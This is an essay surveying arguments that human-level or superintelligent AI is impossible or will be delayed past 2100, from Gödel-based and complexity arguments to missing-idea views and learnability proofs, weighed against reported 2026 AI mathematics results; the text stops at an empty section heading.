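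The derivation assumes only that Ada can do basic arithmetic, draw simple inferences and keep track of her own beliefs, so an immaterial soul with the same certainty would reach the same contradiction. Penrose blamed the contradiction on the assumption that thought is computation, but it arises without that assumption. This removes the main reason Penrose gave for denying that thought is computation, though it doesn't prove that it is.

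Even if Penrose was right that the brain depends on quantum processes no computer can simulate, Chalmers noted in 2010 that these would still be physical processes, so engineers might build a device that used them. A superintelligence need not run on an ordinary computer. But the engineers would first need to understand the physics. McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, took Penrose's two books to argue that nobody can construct an artificial mind without new physics, which Penrose looked for in quantum gravity. Physicists have sought a theory of quantum gravity for most of a century without agreeing on one. If Penrose were right, a delay past 2100 would therefore be quite likely, which makes his argument more useful than Lucas's to someone who believes in delay. However, it depends on a claim about the brain that was supported mainly by the Gödel argument.

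### Bringsjord's classes of machine

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, one of the seven wholehearted sceptics in the 2012 symposium, also argued from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and it can calculate anything that an ordinary computer can. Some problems are beyond it, such as telling for every possible program whether that program will ever stop running. Bringsjord put Turing machines in a class he labelled M2, and imagined machines that could solve such problems in a higher class, M3. As Chalmers reported the argument, it has three steps:

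1. Ordinary AI belongs to M2, and superintelligence would have to belong to M3.
2. A machine in M2 can never create a machine in M3.
3. So a series of machines that starts with ordinary AI will never reach superintelligence.

Chalmers saw no reason why superintelligence would have to belong to M3. If humans are in M2, that class covers an enormous range of intelligence, from mice and apes to Einstein, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that people are near the top of it. The classes also don't depend on speed or on how good a program is, so a home computer from 1985, given unlimited memory and time, belongs to the same class as the largest data centre.

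Chalmers also doubted the claim that no machine in M2 could create one in M3. The theory rules out such a creation only for a computer confined to its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that go beyond what Turing machines can compute, a computer could instruct a factory to build a device that exploits them.

Bringsjord also argued that humans are in M3 and that AI can never leave M2. Chalmers replied that the evidence for putting humans in M3 came from the Gödel arguments, which he thought had failed. If some natural process does put us in M3, engineers might be able to use it too. The argument bears on timing only if superintelligence needs such a process. The wait would then depend on new physics, as it does for Penrose.

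### Dreyfus and skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from everyday experience in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). A beginner at driving or chess follows rules, but an expert mostly sees what the situation calls for. Knowing when a rule applies also takes judgement. "Stop at a red light" doesn't hold when a police officer is waving the traffic through, and a rule about police officers will have its own exceptions. People cope because they have a background understanding of the world that they could never finish spelling out. Dreyfus concluded that a computer applying explicit rules to explicit facts would never think like a person.

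Dreyfus seems to have been right about computers that follow explicit rules. Most AI in 1972 worked that way, and nobody has reached human-level AI by writing more rules. But Chalmers pointed out that Dreyfus allowed that the brain could be another kind of mechanical system, one that works below the level of symbols and rules, as neural networks do. A network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections. No programmer has to write down that police officers outrank traffic lights, because the network can learn this from examples.

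The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks, so in this case people looked for another route and found one. The time it took gives a rough idea of how long such an objection can delay progress. Simple neural networks already existed when Dreyfus wrote, but they didn't set off the current boom until 2012, forty years later. If somebody found an equally good objection to neural networks today, and the next method took as long to mature, it would be ready in 2066.

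### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The fullest recent case for impossibility comes from Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. The second edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, keeps the core argument that Landgrebe and Smith (2022) gave in the first:

1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system.
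2. Nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them run inside a computer.
3. So an AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons.

The book is well regarded among people who wanted a serious opposing argument. The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* looked for the best book-length argument against imminent, world-ending AI that engaged with the technical issues, and chose this one.

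The argument's conclusion does not follow from its premises as they stand. If nobody can model a brain, that counts against brain emulation, but it rules out machine intelligence in general only if an intelligent machine has to be a model of a brain. Chess programs beat every grandmaster without modelling a grandmaster's nervous system. For the conclusion to follow, one would have to show that whatever lets people handle open-ended situations can come only from a system like the brain, and that a computer can't learn it from examples.

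The premise about modelling may also prove less than it seems to, even for emulation. The atmosphere is a complex system too, and meteorologists can't predict whether it will rain in London a month from today, but their simulations still produce realistic storms. Similarly, a simulated brain might be useless for predicting what the original person will say next week and still speak sensibly. The argument has to show that an approximate model would lose intelligence itself, not just accuracy about one particular person.

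Landgrebe and Smith say "never" rather than giving a date. But in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule* (2022), Smith made the weaker claim that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. That would be extremely hard but not impossible, and it allows a crude estimate. Calculus is about 350 years old. If a revolution of that size comes once in 350 years on average, the chance of one in the 74 years to the end of 2100 is about 19%. Somebody who accepted the whole argument and expected mathematics to keep its historical pace should therefore think a delay past 2100 about 80% likely, though neither condition looks safe in December 2026.

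If thought depended on something nonphysical, even a perfect simulation of the brain's physical parts might not behave intelligently. That would be a firmer barrier than complexity. Chalmers had some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical. He still doubted that thought depends on anything nonphysical, but he did not consider the question entirely settled.

### Searle, Block and behaviour without a mind

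In 1980 the philosopher John Searle asked readers to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the symbols, copies out the reply the book prescribes and passes it back. The people outside think they are talking to a fluent speaker, but the man understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program does just what the man does, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

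Many critics reply that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, book and room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese. After more than forty years, neither side has produced an argument that the other accepts.

In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whatever a person types, it finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. The machine would pass for human, yet it plainly has no intelligence, since all it does is look things up. Block concluded that intelligence depends on the process that produces behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

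He may well be right, but nobody could build his machine. If there were just ten sensible choices for each word of a thousand-word conversation, the machine would have to store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real machine that talks sensibly has to produce most of its replies in some other way, so the example is weak evidence that any actual machine lacks intelligence.

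Neither argument gives a reason to expect delay, because the man in Searle's room and Block's machine both answer every question correctly. Chalmers, who measures intelligence by behaviour alone, observed that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Searle stipulated that the room's performance was perfect, so his example can't support the prediction that a machine without understanding must eventually make mistakes, though that is reasonable to suspect.

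### What the mathematics of 2026 counts against

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved several of the best-known open conjectures in mathematics and computer science. On 6 October, OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is extremely hard. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that a single model tried about 4,000 problems and produced these results, mostly from one prompt each, using an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution.

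A month later the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which rules out an exponential advantage for quantum computers when the data are random. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that the company's system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that all the steps were valid.

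These results count most heavily against the idea that deep mathematical insight requires something that no computer has. Penrose made mathematics his test case, and if he were right, we would expect computers to be useful assistants but never to have the important idea. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. In October, according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he thought that a proof needed something beyond current AI and might come in 2050, but it came 35 days later.

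Alpöge chose the approach, so a defender of Penrose could give him the credit. But he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he credits Claude with the crucial steps. Most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt, which leaves hardly any human insight to credit.

This evidence doesn't refute Lucas's argument. Each Lean proof is inside a formal system, so none of them establishes that system's Gödel sentence. In principle, a computer could find a proof of any provable theorem by trying every string of symbols in order of length, so no proof could show that a machine had escaped the limits that Gödel and Turing discovered. For the same reason, the proofs can't settle whether humans belong to Bringsjord's higher class. In 2026, machines found such proofs within hours or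 days, which was surprising because blind search would have taken longer than the age of the universe. The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem doesn't refute Penrose either. It limits how much faster a quantum computer can be, whereas his argument requires physics that no computer could simulate at any speed.

People still cite Gödel's theorem as a limit on AI. *Gödel and the logical limits of AI*, an editorial in The Indian Express, concedes that language models rest on probability and statistics, but argues that these are themselves formal systems. The arithmetic inside a model does follow exact rules, but Gödel's theorem limits what a *consistent* system can prove, and language models often contradict themselves. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, contrasts the "fuzzy and statistical" model with Lean's hyper-literal checker. Together, the two work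 much like a mathematician and a referee. Lucas excused human contradictions because people drop them when they notice them, and the same excuse applies to a system that discards every argument Lean rejects.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument is now weaker, but it has not been refuted. AI systems can now do mathematics that the best mathematicians could not, without containing a model of anyone's brain. If superintelligence needs a revolution in mathematics, that revolution may come sooner than the history of calculus suggests. How much sooner depends on whether AI can invent new mathematics as well as settle old questions. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said that OpenAI's earlier step towards the Riemann hypothesis used many things that people had already toyed with, but that the full proof looked completely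 different at first glance. But developing a mathematical theory of the brain would be a different kind of task from proving a conjecture, because nobody has written down the statement to prove.

The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not affect Searle's argument. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the mathematician Eugenia Cheng, who compared the proof to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter, a great achievement that has nothing to do with mountaineering. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. If Claude understands nothing, perhaps nobody fully understood the proof on the day Alpöge released it. The hypothesis was still proved, which illustrates why Chalmers thought a definition by behaviour was enough.

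The proofs also leave open much of what Dreyfus said about background understanding. Mathematics hardly tests it, because a proof has to state all its assumptions. Planning a wedding depends on many assumptions that nobody states, such as which relatives can't sit together, and Understanding AI suggests that models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems might still struggle with it. Such a model would fall short of superintelligence, but because its designers had not yet worked out how to teach it this understanding. Dreyfus's argument against explicit rules is no basis for estimating how long that will take them.

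## Are we still missing the ideas needed to build it?

Machines as intelligent as people could be possible even though nobody yet knows how to build them. Several philosophers and computer scientists think this is the case, and that building them requires a discovery, which no amount of money or effort can guarantee by a given date. Their view is compatible with machines thinking someday, since it only requires that the discovery could easily take until after 2100.

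### Software before hardware

Chalmers held a mild version of this view in 2010, when he called software, not hardware, "the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI". The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who disagreed with Chalmers about most other things, agreed with him about this. In a post also published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, he argued that people could already build machines with far more computing power than a human mind, but that these machines were nowhere near intelligent, so computing power couldn't be what was missing.

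Both men seem to have been largely wrong, and by 2026 Chalmers himself credited the current boom mainly to computing power. But new ideas still mattered. In 2017 researchers at Google invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In September 2024 OpenAI released a "reasoning model", trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The podcaster Rob Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score on 40 benchmarks, has risen two to three times as fast since then as it did from 2022 to 2024. These two ideas came only seven years apart, so an idea that took another 74 years to find would have to be much harder to find than the transformer was.

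### Creating explanations

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks it is that hard. He has no doubt that human-level AI is possible. The summary of one of his talks, Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, lists his view that AGI is inevitable but very hard, with no sign of its being imminent. His argument, mostly from the essay *Creative blocks* (2012), goes roughly like this:

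1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, including a brain, so AGI is possible.
2. What sets people apart from every other known system is that they create explanations.
3. No mechanical rule turns data into explanations. As the philosopher Karl Popper argued, people guess and then criticise their guesses.
4. A programmer can specify an ordinary program by stating which outputs are correct. Nobody can specify creativity this way, because listing the correct outputs would require already having the new explanations.
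5. So somebody has to work out how minds create explanations before anyone can program a machine to do it, and this is a problem for philosophy.

Deutsch (2019) uses "thinking" only for processes that create explanatory knowledge, and argues that all thinking beings, biological or artificial, must create it in fundamentally the same way. He therefore denies that progress in AI is progress towards AGI. An ordinary AI is good if it does what its makers specified, whereas a person can disobey, change the question or decide that the test is silly.

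The last step of the argument is weak, because evolution produced creative minds without any theory of creativity, and machine learning also works without one. Developers choose a goal and a large adjustable network, and training finds a way to meet the goal that nobody wrote down. Language models write good paragraphs, though no linguist ever produced a theory of how to do so that was complete enough to program. Deutsch published his essay in 2012, the year the current boom began. Gizmodo's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?* notes that the essay opens by complaining that six decades of research had produced virtually no progress.

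Deutsch could reply that models trained on human writing only imitate it. If so, they should never produce knowledge that no human had. Zvi's *AI #189* reports that the results OpenAI released in October 2026 included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. These solutions are new knowledge, which is hard to explain as imitation. But people had posed all these problems, and a proof can show that a statement is true without explaining anything. An AI that noticed a flaw in accepted physics by itself and proposed a better theory would be much harder for Deutsch to dismiss.

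Erik Larson, a computer scientist, makes a similar argument in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), but he thinks the missing piece is a kind of inference. He distinguishes deduction, which applies a rule to a case, from induction, which generalises from many cases. In daily life, people mostly use a third kind, abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Someone who comes home to a wet kitchen floor might suspect the dishwasher or the dog, and will probably settle on one without considering the thousands of other possible causes. Larson argues that older, rule-based AI does deduction, that machine learning does induction, and that no combination of the two adds up to abduction. Nobody has a theory of how to program it. The "myth" of his title is that human-level AI is inevitable, though he doesn't say it is impossible.

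Larson's labels describe how developers train a model better than they describe what the trained model can do. Learning to predict the next word is induction over a vast amount of text, but working out who committed the crime helps a model predict the last chapter of a detective story. AAAI (2025), a report by a panel of researchers for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, credits language models with "surprising abilities in plausible reasoning". Plausible reasoning, like abduction, is sensible but not guaranteed to be correct. The games in which GPT-6 Astra outdid the median human tester are an even better test, because a player has to guess the rules from what happens on the screen.

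Abduction is much easier in a small game than in a kitchen, because a game has few possible rules and the player can test a guess immediately. Larson could fairly say that models still can't do it where anything might be relevant, but he claimed that machines lacked this kind of inference entirely. If they can already do it in simple settings, more of the same training might extend it to harder ones.

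### Why success can look closer than it is

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that AI researchers have so often expected success too early because of four fallacies.

One mistake is to assume that progress on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell repeats the Dreyfus brothers' joke that this is like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The comparison was fairer in 2021, when many of the most famous AI systems could each do one thing, such as play Go. A single model can now write programs, prove theorems and learn unfamiliar games, though it may still not be a step towards general intelligence.

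Mitchell also warns against assuming that tasks are as easy or as hard for machines as they are for people. AI in 2026 illustrates this fallacy well. According to Wiblin, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in the same year that an AI manager ordered 120 eggs for a Stockholm café that had no way to cook them. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that AI will soon succeed at everything else.

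Her next fallacy is what the AI researcher Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics", the habit of naming a program or test after a human ability. If a test is called "reading comprehension", a high score sounds like proof that the machine understands what it reads. Sceptics can make the same mistake with "continual learning", which sounds like a single ability that an intelligent system either has or lacks, though there may be several partial substitutes for it.

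Finally, Mitchell thinks it is a fallacy that intelligence is all in the brain, because human thought also depends on bodies, emotions and other people. The AAAI report's chapter on robots similarly argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge writers assume their readers share, and that a machine can get this knowledge only by acting in the world. But it also finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building robots with human-level abilities or better. If Mitchell is right about bodies, developers might need to give many robots years of practice, but they wouldn't obviously need a new idea.

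These fallacies are good reasons to push back a forecast that relies on them, but they don't show how far. Correcting a date of 2035 for optimism could easily give 2060. To justify a date after 2100, one also needs a reason to think that machines will still lack some particular ability by then.

### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Another objection is that "far more intelligent than people" isn't a clear goal, so nobody can work out how to reach it. After hearing Chalmers speak in 2009, Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Telling them apart would require measuring intelligence, which is notoriously hard. According to Pigliucci, when the audience pressed Chalmers, he appealed to an unspecified quantity, "G", and linked it to unspecified abilities by an unspecified function. Pigliucci added that extrapolating a trend is a bad way to predict anything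 unless one understands the trend's causes, and that nobody understands the causes of intelligence.

Chalmers answered several of these complaints in a paper the following year. He defined the three levels and gave reasons for each premise. He also included the version of the argument that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence, in which growth in one capacity, G, brings growth in another, H. He pointed out that G and H need to rise together only in one type of system that people can build, not in every possible mind. His example of G was programming ability, which is now easier to measure. Evaluators time skilled people on programming tasks and record which tasks an AI can complete. The restatement doesn't guarantee that any particular H will follow. Chalmers thought it more plausible that the ability to do science would follow than the ability to be happy.

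The psychologist Steven Pinker revived the objection in September 2026, in an open letter to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who had challenged him to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined the debate but, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become. He still thought that people who predict disaster treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. In Pinker's view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

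Alexander replied in October that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that he needed nothing more philosophical than this. He said that later models will be more intelligent still, and that although progress will level off somewhere, he saw no good argument that it must stop just below human level. He recalled a 2017 joke paper arguing that machines could never be bigger than people because "size" is not a single quantity (a snake is long but not tall), even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

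In June 2022 Pinker debated by email whether larger language models would become much more capable. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson recalled that Pinker's side had been more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, such as failing to add one trophy to two, and his own side by its abilities. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening had been alive in the afternoon. Later models had no trouble with such questions, so Alexander has the better record on the narrow question of whether models would improve.

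Alexander's main evidence that intelligence is something like a single quantity is statistical. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor, *g*. He cites studies that found similar factors in rats and primates. He then turns to language models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared many models' scores on standard benchmarks, from general knowledge to programming. The single weighted combination of scores that best captured the differences among the models accounted for about 80% of the variance.

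If eight tests all correlated with one another at 0.77, a single factor would account for (1 + 7 × 0.77) ÷ 8, or about 80%, of the variance. The 80% result therefore means that a model's score on one benchmark is usually a good guide to its score on another, which would be surprising if each ability needed its own breakthrough.

There are three reasons not to read more into the large general factor in the models' scores. A large factor appears whenever all the tests correlate, whatever the cause, which is one reason some statisticians call human *g* an artefact. The models also ranged from very weak to very strong, and that range alone can produce a large general factor, as it would in a group of toddlers and adults. Finally, the benchmarks covered only tasks that a computer can mark, so they are weak evidence of how well a model would run a hospital.

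Alexander accepts that models are better at some tasks than others, but argues that if AI keeps improving, it will eventually surpass people even at the things it does worst. His argument holds only if its weakest abilities keep improving too. A machine could keep improving at mathematics without ever becoming a decent manager. His evidence makes that outcome less likely but doesn't rule it out.

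None of this answers Pinker's point about experiments. Even a machine cleverer than any chemist must wait for a reaction to finish. That is a good argument against omniscience and against an intelligence explosion over a single weekend. But human scientists must wait too, and a machine that learned much more than they do from each experiment could still far surpass them well before 2100.

### What 76% of AI researchers doubted

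People who think an idea is missing often cite the AAAI report's survey, which asked, among other things, how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The association had invited its community to take part in the survey, and 475 people did. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, 53% were in North America, and about a fifth of all respondents were students.

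Fortune (2025) presented this result as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that "just scaling up" language models would not lead to human-level AI. But the question covered all current approaches, not just language models, so the respondents' answer was more sceptical than LeCun's. Fewer than 475 people may have answered it, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots.

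About 62% of the respondents thought that human-level reasoning would require AI to be at least half symbolic, meaning that it would manipulate explicit facts and rules as older AI did. That was a reasonable guess in early 2025, but it looks less plausible now. In May 2026 a general-purpose language model from OpenAI disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Wiblin says it reasoned step by step in ordinary words, without mathematical software.

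The survey question had no date in it, which limits what the answers can show about 2100. A researcher who expected the missing idea in 2030 and one who expected it in 2130 would both have answered "unlikely". Researchers can doubt current methods and still expect human-level AI fairly soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives 2047 as the median date for human-level AI from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The 76% were predicting that the field would need something new, and it would be strange if nobody found anything new in 75 years.

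### The abilities said to be missing

According to The Decoder, the panel also listed abilities it thought AI lacked, including long-term planning, continual learning (continuing to learn after training ends), memory for particular past events, and an understanding of causes and of the physical world. Wiblin recalls that through 2025, guests on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast were saying that AI couldn't do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable, or learned continually, or grew up as animals do.

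In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy called AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, "slop", and thought that making them work would take another decade. Two months later he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". The main change was the release of Claude Opus 4.5, which could work on substantial programming projects for hours without supervision. By July 2026, the best models often completed software tasks that would take a professional 12 to 24 hours. Wiblin found no progress on continual learning or "world models" (internal models of how the world works) that would explain the change. His best explanation was that scaling and reinforcement learning had worked yet again.

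Models could get much better at long tasks without a new idea. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%. Someone watching the weaker model fail might well conclude that it lacks a special faculty for planning, when it mostly needs a lower error rate. But models still plan badly in messy work such as running a shop, so that faculty may matter there.

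**Continual learning** is still missing in the full sense. A model's network normally stays fixed after training, so the model doesn't get better at a job by doing it for a year, as a new employee would. Developers compensate by letting it keep notes or earlier reasoning. The choice of substitute can matter a lot. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the unfamiliar games with its past reasoning preserved than with only its own notes. A better substitute might be enough for AI to replace experienced staff, or somebody might first have to invent real continual learning.

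Wiblin wrote in July 2026 that models were still "much, much weaker" than people at learning from few examples and at handling situations far from their training. The September results on the games are evidence against his claim, but only in one narrow kind of setting. They don't show that a model could learn a new trade from a few weeks of watching, and producing a model that learns new games quickly took an enormous amount of training. But a developer has to do that training only once, and the amount would matter much less if the resulting model could then learn quickly in every setting.

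The geometry result of May 2026 was an early test of whether AI can have original insights. An AI disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians gave several reasons why it had succeeded where people had not. Most of them had believed the conjecture, so they hadn't tried to disprove it. The disproof also needed a technique from a distant field and a lot of tedious work that had put off at least one person who tried the same approach. Wiblin was impressed but not persuaded. He was a little surprised that AI hadn't done more in mathematics, and said he would change his mind if models began to have flashes of insight.

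The 90 solutions from OpenAI arrived three months later, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis about a month after that. Experts had not expected anything like this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. The most confident quarter of experts put the chance at 81% or more, and the least confident quarter at 30% or less. By the end of 2026, AI had settled two of the seven problems. It is hard to say whether any of the proofs involved a flash of insight, and it is not obvious why that should matter if patient search finds the answer anyway. There is much less evidence from fields outside mathematics where no computer can check the result.

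The record so far should make anyone cautious about the next list of missing abilities. Gradual improvement closed some of the gaps, and people found ways to work around others. But the remaining gaps may have lasted because they are harder, so they won't necessarily all close in the same way.

### Why an unknown discovery doesn't mean a late one

Popper argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, and the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point with the wheel. To predict its invention, a person would have to describe a wheel, and would then have invented it. If human-level AI depends on an idea that nobody has had, nobody can say when such AI will arrive.

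The difficulty of predicting when a new idea will arrive is as much a problem for people who expect a long delay as for people who expect a short one. Fermat's last theorem took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. But in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and within about a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Even Deutsch allowed, at the end of *Creative blocks*, that only one idea might be missing, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

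Suppose one idea is missing, and each year there is the same chance of finding it until somebody does. If the average wait is *T* years, the chance that the wait is longer than *t* years is e^(−t/T). The last row of the table is for someone who doesn't know which average is right and gives each a one in three chance.

| Average wait for the idea | Found within 10 years | Found after 2100 |
|---|---|---|
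| 10 years | 63% | less than 0.1% |
| 50 years | 18% | 23% |
| 200 years | 5% | 69% |
| Any of these, equally likely | 29% | 31% |

Complete uncertainty about the wait gives a 31% chance of a delay past 2100 and a 29% chance that the idea arrives by 2036. Anyone who uses researchers' ignorance to defend the first figure has to accept the second as well.

The number of missing ideas also matters. If only one is missing, with an average wait of 60 years, the chance that it arrives after 2100 is 29%, and the chance that it arrives within ten years is 15%. If three are missing, and people must find them one after another at an average of 20 years each, the chance of finishing after 2100 is still 29%, but the chance of finishing within ten years is just over 1%. Two people could therefore agree about 2100 but differ by a factor of ten about the next decade. Wiblin says the possibility that AI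 lacks crucial abilities is one of four main reasons why people in the AI industry disagree so widely, with some expecting superintelligence in 2028 and others not for another 15 to 25 years, or until around 2051 at the latest.

These figures assume that something is missing. The agents of late 2025 are a reason to doubt that, and someone who thinks it equally likely that current methods will be enough would halve the 31% to about 15%. The figures also assume that the search continues at a constant rate. If AI can already solve problems that the best mathematicians could not, it might find the missing idea sooner than people would, depending on what kind of idea it is. A machine can test an improved learning algorithm thousands of times a day, but it is much less clear how a machine, or anyone else, would test the kind of philosophical theory of creativity that Deutsch thinks we need.

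## Has it been proved that human-level AI cannot be learned in practical time?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have proved that no machine can learn to behave like a person in a practical amount of time. They conclude that anything AI developers build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be like a human mind. Such a proof would be a much firmer barrier than a missing idea, because neither a clever idea nor a bigger data centre could get round it. A missing idea could turn up next year or in two hundred years.

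Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, cognitive scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, grant that human thought is a kind of computation, unlike Lucas and Penrose, who thought Gödel's theorem showed that minds are not machines. They also accept that a program that behaves like a person could exist, but argue that nobody could find it by training a machine on examples. Their result is the "Ingenia theorem", named after Dr Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who tries to do this. The mathematics seems to be sound, given a standard assumption, but the theorem concerns a much harder problem than the one real developers face.

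### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists judge a method by how fast its running time grows with *n*, the size of the problem. They call a method tractable if it takes polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows like *n*³ or some other fixed power of *n*. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps is intractable. When *n* is 10, *n*³ and 2ⁿ are about equal, at 1,000 and 1,024. When *n* is 100, a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes *n*³ steps in a thousandth of a second but needs about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps.

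P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Sudoku is an example, since checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in (Quanta Magazine, 2023). A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think that P ≠ NP, which means that no such method exists.

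A computer may also make random choices as it works. A randomised polynomial-time method must finish quickly and give the right answer to any input with a probability of, say, two thirds. That is good enough in practice, because taking the majority answer from 101 runs reduces the chance of error to less than one in a thousand. The Ingenia theorem is meant to exclude these methods too.

### Dr Ingenia's problem

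Dr Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. The data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues define her problem as follows:

- A situation *s* is a string of *n* zeros and ones, and a behaviour is a shorter or longer string of the same kind. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those that a person might display in situation *s*.
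- A distribution, *D*, gives the probability of each pair of situation and behaviour. Dr Ingenia's examples come from *D*.
- She must find a program *A*, no longer than a limit *K*, that picks a human behaviour more often than chance would: Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).
- She need only succeed with probability δ(*n*).

Both ε and δ can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If *n* is 1,000, beating chance by one in a million could be enough. Van Rooij and colleagues made the task this easy on purpose. They reason that if even Dr Ingenia can't manage it, real engineers with messy data and higher standards can't either.

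### More situations than atoms

A string of n bits (zeros or ones) can encode 2ⁿ possible situations, a number that quickly becomes enormous as n grows. The sentence "Could you pass me the salt please?" has 34 characters, or 272 bits at eight bits per character.

| Situation | Bits | Number of possible situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten yes-or-no facts | 10 | 1,024 |
| A sentence of 34 characters | 272 | about 8 × 10⁸¹ |
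| A page of 3,000 characters | 24,000 | about 10⁷²²⁵ |
| A black-and-white picture of 1,000 × 1,000 dots | 1,000,000 | about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ |

Even a table with an entry for every string the length of a request for salt would need more entries than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The outline of a University of Salzburg lecture, *What is Intelligence?*, describes this as "why 34 bytes beat the universe". Most of these strings are gibberish, but a table of only the sensible ones would also soon become too big as the strings got longer, like Block's imaginary machine that stores conversations.

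No machine can behave like a person by looking up every answer in a table, and no training set can include more than a tiny fraction of the situations the machine will meet. But a short rule can cover a vast number of situations. One line of code can classify any photograph as mostly dark or mostly light, and that rule would be easy to learn from a few examples. The size of the table therefore doesn't show that learning is intractable. Showing that requires a proof that no fast method can find the rule.

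### How the proof works

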